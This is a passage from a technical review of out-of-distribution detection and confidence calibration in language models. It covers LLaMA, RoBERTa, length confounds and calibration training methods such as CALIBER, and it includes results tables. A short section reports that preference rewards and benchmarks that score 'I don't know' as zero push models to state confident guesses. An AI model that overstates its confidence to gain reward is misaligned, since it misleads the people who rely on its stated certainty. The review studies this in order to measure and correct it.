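Liu and colleagues used SST-2 film reviews and 20 Newsgroups posts as familiar data, and unrelated collections as unfamiliar data. To test detection of new classes, they took banking requests from CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, and treated half of the intents as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar. They did the same with travel requests. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

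| Familiar data | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Confidence | 90.5 | 93.9 | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| | Energy | 36.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| | Cosine | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Confidence | 44.1 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 61.6 |
| | Energy | 57.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 100 |
| | Cosine | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
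| Half of banking intents | Confidence | 72.0 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| | Energy | 72.2 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 82.6 |
| | Mahalanobis | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 95.1 |
| | Cosine | 89.1 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 |
| Half of travel intents | Confidence | 58.4 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 73.9 |
| | Energy | 63.7 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 75.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 89.5 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 95.9 |
| | Cosine | 88.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 97.6 |

Confidence was better at detecting new banking and travel intents in larger models. But with SST-2 as the in-distribution data, the largest of the four models had the worst detection from confidence, and on 20 Newsgroups there was no clear trend with size. Mahalanobis distance beat confidence in all sixteen comparisons, by at least 5 points.

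Feature distance got better at detecting new intents as the models grew, but it had little room to improve on unrelated collections. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar travel requests, cosine distance accepted 73.8% of unfamiliar ones at 7 billion parameters and 7.6% at 65 billion. On banking requests, however, Mahalanobis distance was no better at 30 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and nearly all of the improvement came at 65 billion.

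Liu and colleagues don't explain why confidence got worse on SST-2. Models of similar size can differ more than the four LLaMA models do. On SST-2, confidence had an AUROC of 41.3% for OPT-6.7B, an earlier Meta model, compared with 90.5% for LLaMA-7B. Mahalanobis distance was above 98% for both.

These results make it hard to say how good a model is at detection without specifying the detection method. On newsgroup posts, LLaMA-7B had an AUROC of 44.1% with confidence and 99.7% with Mahalanobis distance, and a single measure of the model's calibration can't predict both.

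### What fine-tuning changes

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to output the correct class name. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. All figures are percentages.

| Familiar data | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Mahalanobis before | Mahalanobis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.6 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
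| 20 Newsgroups | 94.4 | 44.1 | 95.9 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Half of banking intents | 97.3 | 72.0 | 93.6 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
| Half of travel intents | 99.1 | 58.4 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |

After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than the untuned 65-billion-parameter model's on all four datasets. Fine-tuning evidently mattered more for confidence-based detection than having nine times as many parameters.

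However, a little training can make detection worse. With ten SST-2 examples per class, LLaMA-7B was 85.7% accurate, but its confidence had an AUROC of 77.1%, down from 90.5% before training. With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance fell to 50% on every dataset because a single example doesn't show how much a class varies. Cosine distance still scored between 90.5% and 99.1%.

Liu and colleagues also used SST-2 to compare this *generative* fine-tuning with the more common approach of replacing LLaMA's output layer with a new classifier. Generative fine-tuning consistently gave better detection, especially for the distance scores, and detection stayed stable for longer as training continued.

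They argue that generating a class name is closer to what LLaMA learned to do in pre-training, so its representations may need to change less than when it trains with an unfamiliar classifier. Plots of the representations support this. Familiar texts moved into a separate cluster for each class, but these clusters stayed apart from the unfamiliar texts. This comparison covers one dataset and one model size. Even with generative fine-tuning, training for too long could still make detection worse, mainly for confidence and energy.

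### RoBERTa before any fine-tuning

A model smaller than LLaMA can also detect unrelated text almost perfectly. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used Mahalanobis distance with the base version of RoBERTa to separate newsgroup posts from seven other text collections. The AUROCs were 99.0% to 100% without fine-tuning and 94.5% to 98.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup labels. When the task was to tell IMDB film reviews from SST-2 reviews, the AUROC was 99.6% before fine-tuning and 89.3% after.

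The untuned model did about as well as guessing on the classification tasks, with 5.3% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups and 50% on IMDB. So detection can be near-perfect even when a model's confidence is not calibrated and it cannot classify the text correctly. Xu and colleagues' earlier results with RoBERTa and film reviews also suggested this.

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the harm from fine-tuning to how it rearranges the model's representations. In the untuned model, the newsgroup posts lie in one tight cluster, far from other kinds of text. One pass of fine-tuning raises the average angle between the centres of the 20 classes from 1.5 to 91 degrees, because the model has to separate the classes to classify the posts. Unfamiliar texts then tend to land in the gaps between the class clusters, where they are harder to distinguish from familiar ones.

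Fine-tuning can make the same model worse at detecting a new domain but better at detecting new classes from the same source. When Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news articles into familiar and unfamiliar categories, untuned RoBERTa placed both in the same cluster. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 55.0% to 87.7%, and that of distance to nearby familiar texts from 81.6% to 92.5%.

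The suggested compromise is to stop fine-tuning early. Training only a classifier on top of an unchanged RoBERTa would preserve the original distances, but this reached only 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage over RoBERTa to the wider angles between its representations. The average cosine similarity between two requests in CLINC150 was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, or angles of about 62 and 2.4 degrees. They argue that RoBERTa's representations lie in such a narrow cone that cosine distance barely separates them.

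But AUROC depends only on the order of the distances, and very small angles can still be in the right order. Without fine-tuning, cosine distance reached 99.8% on 20 Newsgroups with both models. It did worse with RoBERTa on SST-2 (91.9% against 99.0%), so the cone may matter on some data, though the models also differ in size, training data and architecture, any of which could explain the gap.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

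Zhang's likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original model ($p_{\text{base}}$) and the fine-tuned one ($p_{\text{tuned}}$), needs no class labels and no confidence in an answer. Its logarithm is a sum over the text's tokens:

$$\log S(x) = \sum_{t} \bigl[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, should make legal text more probable and so lower its score.

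With Llama 2 as the base, the ratio detected new kinds of request with an AUROC of 99.4% on ROSTD and 99.3% on SNIPS. On CLINC150 its AUROC was 91.7%, well below the 98.2% of a distance detector that uses class labels. The results for the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions differed by at most 0.2 points on each dataset.

The ratio works less well when the base model represents the unfamiliar text poorly. On SMS spam, it had an AUROC of 86.6% with the smaller model and 81.0% with the larger one, while the fine-tuned model's probability alone reached about 96% with both. Zhang suggests this is because spammers deliberately misspell words, so their messages don't resemble the ordinary language the base model represents.

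Short questions are also difficult to detect. Zhang tried to detect general reading questions with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21.4%. Using the ratio for the model's answer given the question raised this to 73.9%. But the same method scored only 0.5% when a legal model received questions about everyday physical tasks, while the ratio for the answer text alone reached 99.2%. Choosing between these versions would be hard without knowing what unfamiliar questions to expect.

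### How much of this is text length?

In Zhang's experiments, the fine-tuned model's total probability had an AUROC of 0.8% with newsgroup posts as familiar data and SST-2 reviews as unfamiliar data. The posts are much longer, so this is the same length effect that Arora and colleagues found with IMDB and SST-2 reviews. Reversing the score would give 99.2%, so a detector could appear near-perfect on this pair while measuring little except length.

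*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tests how much text length contributes to detection scores. It sorts texts into groups of similar length, draws equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts from each group, and calculates the AUROC on this matched sample.

One score, adapted from a method for checking generated answers, measures how widely the representations of a text's tokens spread and how much they shift from layer to layer. With spam as the unfamiliar class, its AUROC fell from 91.9% before matching to 53.0% after. For detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), it fell from 83.6% to 45.5%. Both matched results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

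Length doesn't account for every good result. A score based on distances to reference texts fell only from 89.0% to 82.8% on spam. Another, which follows how distance varies across layers, rose from 52.8% to 80.5%, so differences in length can also hide a useful signal. (For one of the scores tested, matching kept only 30% of the spam test messages, so these results describe the lengths that spam and ordinary messages share.)

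Saghir tested models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters and did not repeat the LLaMA or RoBERTa experiments. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Uppaal and colleagues report matching text lengths across datasets, and some of their scores might fall if lengths were matched. But newsgroup posts and IMDB reviews are both fairly long, and RoBERTa still separated them with an AUROC of 99.0%.

Saghir's own results also suggest that distance captures more than length. When texts were matched by word count, distance to nearby reference texts reached 90.4% for separating sports from world news and 92.1% on ROSTD, but only 57.3% on new banking intents. These results came from a 600-million-parameter model and a different collection from the one in LLaMA's banking test, so they don't show that LLaMA's result on that test depends on length.

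### When unfamiliar texts are closer

Some distance scores rank familiar and unfamiliar text backwards even after length matching. Saghir treated ordinary messages as familiar and hateful ones as unfamiliar, then measured distance using nine features of how representations change across the model's layers. The AUROC was 44.4%, so the hateful messages tended to be slightly closer to the reference data. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 64.4%, so the features did contain useful information. Distance also ranked toxic comments (46.7%) and ironic tweets (43.5%) backwards.

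The reason is that distance from the reference point depends on both where a group is centred and how widely it spreads. In one dimension, with the reference point at zero, the average squared distance is

$$\text{(distance of the group's centre)}^2 + \text{variance within the group}$$

If familiar texts are centred at 0 with a variance of 9, their average squared distance from 0 is 9. If unfamiliar texts are centred at 1 with a variance of 1, their average squared distance from 0 is only 2. The hateful messages had this pattern, with a centre that was farther away but a tighter grouping.

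To test the explanation, Saghir adjusted the features so that both groups had the same spread. The AUROC for hateful messages rose to 54.5%, but the AUROC for spam fell from 74.2% to 63.6%, because spam's wider spread had been helping detection. The adjustment also requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar, so it isn't a practical fix.

More conventional distances can fail in the same direction. On ToxicChat, where toxic and non-toxic messages come from the same collection, distance to nearby reference texts had an AUROC of 30.2%, below the 50% expected by chance.

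*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a detector of harmful text that learns only from safe prompts. In a preliminary test, Mahalanobis distance separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for straight-line distance. The full method compares each text's neighbours in three representation models. When set to catch 95% of a collection of offensive tweets, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%.

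However, the safe prompts came mainly from collections of instructions for AI assistants, while much of the harmful text came from social media, so the detector may partly be distinguishing instructions from tweets. That difference is absent in ToxicChat, which may be one reason distance did so much worse there.

### Detectors for summaries and translations

Models that write summaries or translations have no class probabilities to use as confidence, so researchers often average the representations of all the tokens in a text and measure how far that average is from the averages of familiar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose each familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between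 averages can separate them.

AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to give more weight, and can learn this from familiar texts alone. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. It detected articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 69.0% for Mahalanobis distance on averaged representations. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar articles, it cut the share of unfamiliar ones wrongly accepted across four sources from 27.8% for the best earlier method to 4.7%. On English-to-French translation, it cut this share only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so it still missed most unfamiliar text.

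The perplexity of the model's own summaries is the closest equivalent here to confidence in an answer. Its mean AUROC was 63.8%, and for the CNN and Daily Mail articles it was 41.7%, which is worse than guessing. AP-OOD averaged 96.4% when applied to the representations of the same summaries. As with LLaMA, the model's representations contained information about unfamiliar text that its output probabilities didn't reveal.

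### Size and the choice of detector

More recent evidence suggests that the choice between distance-like detectors matters less in larger models. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared Mahalanobis distance with a detector that learns the local pattern of familiar representations. Neither used class labels or changed the underlying model. With BERT, the better detector depended on the dataset. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, both detectors improved with size and the gap became negligible.

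This agrees with the LLaMA results for distance on new intents, but neither detector uses confidence, so it doesn't suggest that confidence will eventually match distance. Greater size may not remove every error. Li and colleagues found that larger image models and more training data improve results on detection benchmarks, but even a very large model confused some familiar and unfamiliar images because their representations were too similar.

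## Large language models on questions they cannot answer

The builders of a banking chatbot can collect banking requests and measure how far each new message lies from them. This is hard to do for a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet. Researchers can't easily tell which questions are out-of-distribution for such a model, so they mostly test it on questions it is likely to get wrong.

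### Finding unfamiliar questions

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical obstacles to using a model's training data. Developers often keep the data private. Even when it is available, calculating statistics over all of it would take too much computation, and a small sample could misrepresent such varied text.

Checking whether a single question is new can be hard too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. Five of those it labeled as open already had published solutions.

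Researchers therefore use several substitutes. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, for which Scale AI calculates each model's calibration error from its stated confidence. Other tests ask for obscure facts, such as the year in which a small Colombian municipality was founded. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses new reasoning questions generated by algorithm, which models were unlikely to have trained on. Researchers can also train a model to state its confidence on one task, such as mathematics, and then test it on another. The second task is unfamiliar only relative to the confidence training, because the pre-training text may well contain the facts it asks for.

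In these tests, "detection" nearly always means failure detection. As with classifiers, AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores, and ECE can be low even if every answer has the same confidence.

Unlike a softmax classifier, though, a language model can state a confidence of 0% or decline to answer, so it can be calibrated on questions that it always gets wrong. (Failure detection has no meaning on such a set, because there are no right answers to rank above the wrong ones.)

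A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in one answer from the chance that the model answers the question correctly. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed, the ideal confidence is 60% for the question, but 100% or 0% for any single answer, depending on whether it is correct. One wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model cannot answer the question.

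### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reports a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, and nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

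These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex $s$ and minimum age $a$. The model guesses the age at death, $k$, and states the probability that the guess is within $r$ years of the truth, where $r$ is 1, 5, 10 or 20. US life tables give the true probability:

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a, s)\, q_i(s)$$

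Here $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. For the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the easiest, these figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

This pattern appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. Between the hardest and easiest questions, accuracy rose by 82.4 points but confidence by only 46.3, or 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. The straight line through both results is

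$$\text{confidence} = 28.8 + 0.56 \times \text{accuracy}$$

A model on this line is calibrated only where its accuracy is about 66%. Its confidence is 51% on a test where it scores 40%, so it looks overconfident, and 79% on a test where it scores 90%, so it looks underconfident.

This doesn't have to harm detection. If confidence followed the line exactly, harder questions would still get lower confidence, in the same order as under perfect calibration. But Michael and colleagues think the pattern arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and noise changes that order.

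The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six, with an average ECE of 3.7 points versus 15.0. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 versus 0.48). Yet they were hardly better at guessing ages (54.2% versus 52.8%). Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, was close to the worst case for a detector because its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

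LifeEval may make the models that did well look better than they are, because each question indicates its own difficulty. A guess within one year is clearly less likely to be right than a guess within twenty, whereas a question about an obscure municipality contains no such clue.

Sun and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1 (2024), overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 points. Their average confidence was similar, though their accuracy differed a lot. For GPT-4o (2024) and o1, when confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 25. People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%.

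### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models tend to be better calibrated, but they are still overconfident. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each statistic, the models had to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The statistics were calculated from raw data and don't appear word for word in published sources.

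The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (both from late 2025).

Nine of the models could reason for longer before answering. Across all nine, more reasoning made the ranges wider but didn't significantly improve accuracy or the share of ranges that contained the truth. It did help some models, such as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, whose typical error was 70.6% at low effort and 37.3% at high effort.

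Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen them. It multiplies all of a model's ranges on one dataset by the same factor. Like temperature scaling with two labels, this corrects the scale without changing which answers are least certain.

Larger instruction-tuned models also tend to be better calibrated than smaller ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, from June 2026, tested a small and a large version of each of three models on multiple-choice exam questions. In chat format, Llama 3.1 (2024) had an ECE of 16.7 points with 8 billion parameters and 10.9 with 70 billion. ECE fell from 24.2 to 13.7 between the smaller and larger versions of Qwen3 (2025), and from 42.1 to 24.5 for Gemma 3 (2025). But the larger Gemma's ECE was still higher than the 6.2 points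 the smaller one had before instruction tuning.

### Frontier models in 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence on frontier models therefore comes from outside researchers.

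OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, can look calibrated or badly overconfident depending on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the model's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by AI agents and found that the model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also from mid-2026, was close to calibrated on the standard version of that test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

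GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was also of little use for catching errors in the buried version. The model gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Flagging the other five would have caught four wrong answers and missed 22.

Khaitan and colleagues found the largest gap between estimated and actual success. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of success on each conjecture before trying to prove or disprove it. After the researchers removed conjectures that already had solutions or had faulty wording, 87 remained. The model's mean estimate was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%.

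| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 51.3 points, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by always stating 50%. But the AUROC was 71.4%, so the estimates helped to pick out solvable problems. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

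But there were only nine successes, so a rough 95% interval for the AUROC is wide, from about 52% to 91%. Some of the solved conjectures are also closely related. The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance. Three of them turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions.

Most available figures for models from autumn 2026 concern whether they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to test both recall and recognition of gaps in knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by the much smaller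 LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model can identify which questions it would get wrong, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

### How training on human preferences raises confidence

Developers train most chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to favour the kind they prefer while staying close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard formulation, the ideal result is

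$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is a reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a calibrated base model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the reward for the first is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, its probability rises to 92%. The higher reward may reflect only a clearer or more assured style, in which case the first answer is still right 60% of the time.

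*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites earlier work suggesting that the reward is often higher for confident answers, whether or not they are right. Benchmarks may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

The June study also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. It presented the same answer either as the model's earlier response or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Percentage confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, though the difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama to 35 for the larger Qwen. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by an average of 18 points.

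### Attempts to restore calibration

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, from August 2026, tested ways to repair four models from 2023 and 2024 that had trained on human preferences. One was *calibration-aware fine-tuning*, which trains the model further with an objective meant to restore calibration. The paper's own method, CALM, solves two problems together:

$$\max_{\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\,[H(p_{\alpha,\theta})] \quad \text{where } \theta \text{ minimises the training loss for that } \alpha$$

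Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\alpha$ is a set of adjustments, including a separate temperature for each token in the vocabulary. The outer problem spreads the predictions out as much as possible, as measured by entropy $H$, and needs no labels. The inner problem keeps the model fitted to the training answers.

In the cross-domain test, the models were trained on general instructions and then answered multiple-choice exam questions. ECE is in percentage points and accuracy in percent.

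| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, calibration-aware fine-tuning | ECE, CALM | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.84 | 25.13 | 17.07 | 10.50 | 66.80 | 64.45 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.81 | 9.53 | 17.50 | 3.80 | 44.70 | 44.95 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.15 | 6.08 | 18.13 | 8.78 | 59.70 | 58.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.51 | 27.35 | 20.43 | 8.22 | 59.80 | 51.60 |

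Temperature scaling worsened calibration in two of the models. When the temperature was fitted on exam questions instead, ECE was between 2.2 and 5.9 for all four, so the method works but the temperature doesn't transfer. CALM improved calibration in every model, though Mistral lost 8 points of accuracy. Oddly, ECE was higher for Llama (17.5) and Mistral (25.3) when CALM was trained on exam questions than when it was trained on general instructions.

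The paper measures calibration and accuracy, but not whether confidence separates right from wrong answers. CALM works by discouraging confident predictions, and earlier experiments with label smoothing showed that doing so can improve calibration but make detection worse.

### CALIBER: confidence trained on mathematics

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues measured both in *CALIBER* (June 2026). They trained two models from Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested them on other mathematics problems (BigMathDigits), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

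The method, also called CALIBER, has the model state its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first statement is the share of 32 attempts at the same question that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. On average, this penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. The model also gets a reward for right answers.

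Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with the starting model and five other ways of training it:

- RLVR rewards only right answers.
- RLCR also trains the confidence stated after answering to match whether that answer was right.
- COREA-lite trains it to match the share of successful attempts.
- DCPO-lite uses the average of those two targets.
- CoCA-lite trains only a confidence stated before reasoning, to match the share of successful attempts.

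In the tables, AUROC measures failure detection within each test set. ECE is in percentage points, and AUROC and accuracy are in percent. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test set | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | Starting model | 20.8 | 0.208 | 64.4 | 76.1 |
| | RLVR | 21.1 | 0.210 | 50.2 | 78.9 |
| | RLCR | 9.2 | 0.142 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
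| | COREA-lite | 7.9 | 0.142 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| | CoCA-lite | 7.0 | 0.151 | 68.1 | 80.1 |
| | DCPO-lite | 5.9 | 0.136 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| | CALIBER | 2.8 | 0.130 | 80.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA | Starting model | 41.9 | 0.415 | 58.4 | 35.7 |
| | RLVR | 60.9 | 0.609 | 50.3 | 38.6 |
| | RLCR | 14.9 | 0.265 | 60.1 | 38.7 |
| | COREA-lite | 21.8 | 0.278 | 62.2 | 37.9 |
| | CoCA-lite | 38.7 | 0.384 | 55.3 | 38.8 |
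| | DCPO-lite | 12.7 | 0.252 | 59.9 | 37.3 |
| | CALIBER | 9.3 | 0.246 | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| TriviaQA | Starting model | 27.6 | 0.269 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| | RLVR | 31.7 | 0.303 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| | RLCR | 16.1 | 0.198 | 81.4 | 63.6 |
| | COREA-lite | 12.1 | 0.177 | 84.0 | 65.2 |
| | CoCA-lite | 13.0 | 0.235 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| | DCPO-lite | 14.1 | 0.196 | 78.9 | 63.7 |
| | CALIBER | 8.2 | 0.173 | 80.9 | 63.0 |
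| SimpleQA | Starting model | 72.0 | 0.585 | 59.2 | 5.1 |
| | RLVR | 78.9 | 0.687 | 62.7 | 4.9 |
| | RLCR | 54.6 | 0.399 | 65.5 | 4.9 |
| | COREA-lite | 46.4 | 0.311 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| | CoCA-lite | 66.1 | 0.503 | 55.7 | 5.4 |
| | DCPO-lite | 54.0 | 0.382 | 66.9 | 5.0 |
| | CALIBER | 29.6 | 0.163 | 66.9 | 5.0 |

And these are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model:

| Test set | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
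|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | Starting model | 13.7 | 0.144 | 60.9 | 75.1 |
| | RLVR | 16.2 | 0.166 | 52.8 | 83.3 |
| | RLCR | 2.9 | 0.110 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| | COREA-lite | 3.9 | 0.114 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| | CoCA-lite | 2.3 | 0.143 | 50.8 | 82.8 |
| | DCPO-lite | 2.7 | 0.115 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| | CALIBER | 2.2 | 0.115 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| GPQA | Starting model | 24.8 | 0.259 | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| | RLVR | 40.0 | 0.399 | 50.3 | 59.9 |
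| | RLCR | 13.0 | 0.260 | 61.8 | 42.8 |
| | COREA-lite | 9.0 | 0.212 | 73.3 | 58.8 |
| | CoCA-lite | 19.0 | 0.273 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| | DCPO-lite | 10.0 | 0.232 | 69.7 | 55.7 |
| | CALIBER | 2.5 | 0.205 | 73.1 | 58.0 |
| TriviaQA | Starting model | 29.8 | 0.300 | 59.7 | 52.6 |
| | RLVR | 41.8 | 0.418 | 50.9 | 57.4 |
| | RLCR | 14.4 | 0.197 | 80.8 | 56.2 |
| | COREA-lite | 18.3 | 0.197 | 86.8 | 57.0 |
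| | CoCA-lite | 18.3 | 0.269 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| | DCPO-lite | 11.9 | 0.177 | 83.9 | 54.9 |
| | CALIBER | 11.1 | 0.170 | 85.7 | 57.0 |
| SimpleQA | Starting model | 88.7 | 0.849 | 58.3 | 3.6 |
| | RLVR | 94.2 | 0.936 | 50.6 | 5.1 |
| | RLCR | 43.7 | 0.268 | 67.0 | 4.9 |
| | COREA-lite | 49.2 | 0.295 | 68.3 | 4.9 |
| | CoCA-lite | 75.6 | 0.618 | 48.7 | 4.9 |
| | DCPO-lite | 37.4 | 0.193 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
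| | CALIBER | 39.9 | 0.214 | 67.3 | 4.9 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight comparisons but the highest AUROC in only two, one of them a tie. A low ECE can be misleading. With CoCA-lite, the larger model's ECE on mathematics was 2.3, almost the best, but its AUROC was 50.8% because it gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

### Lower confidence on SimpleQA without better detection

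On SimpleQA, the smaller model had an AUROC of 66.9% with both CALIBER and DCPO-lite, but its ECE was 29.6 with CALIBER and 54.0 with DCPO-lite. The model was right only about 5% of the time with either method, so nearly all of the ECE was overconfidence. CALIBER lowered mean confidence from about 59% to 35%, which brought it closer to the model's actual accuracy but didn't make it any easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

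After CALIBER, the smaller model's mean confidence was 46.8% for right answers and 33.9% for wrong ones. Multiplying every confidence by 0.145 would lower the overall mean to 5%, the model's accuracy. This would limit ECE to at most 10 points but leave the AUROC unchanged at 66.9%. Giving every answer a confidence of 5% would reduce ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.048, better than CALIBER's 0.163, but the AUROC would drop to 50%.

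Across all seven methods, lower ECE tended to go with higher AUROC. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the published results, where a positive value means that better calibrated versions detected failures better. The "four methods" are the ones that train the confidence stated after answering (RLCR, COREA-lite, DCPO-lite and CALIBER).

| Test set | 7B, all seven | 7B, four methods | 30B, all seven | 30B, four methods |
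|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| GPQA | 0.61 | −1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
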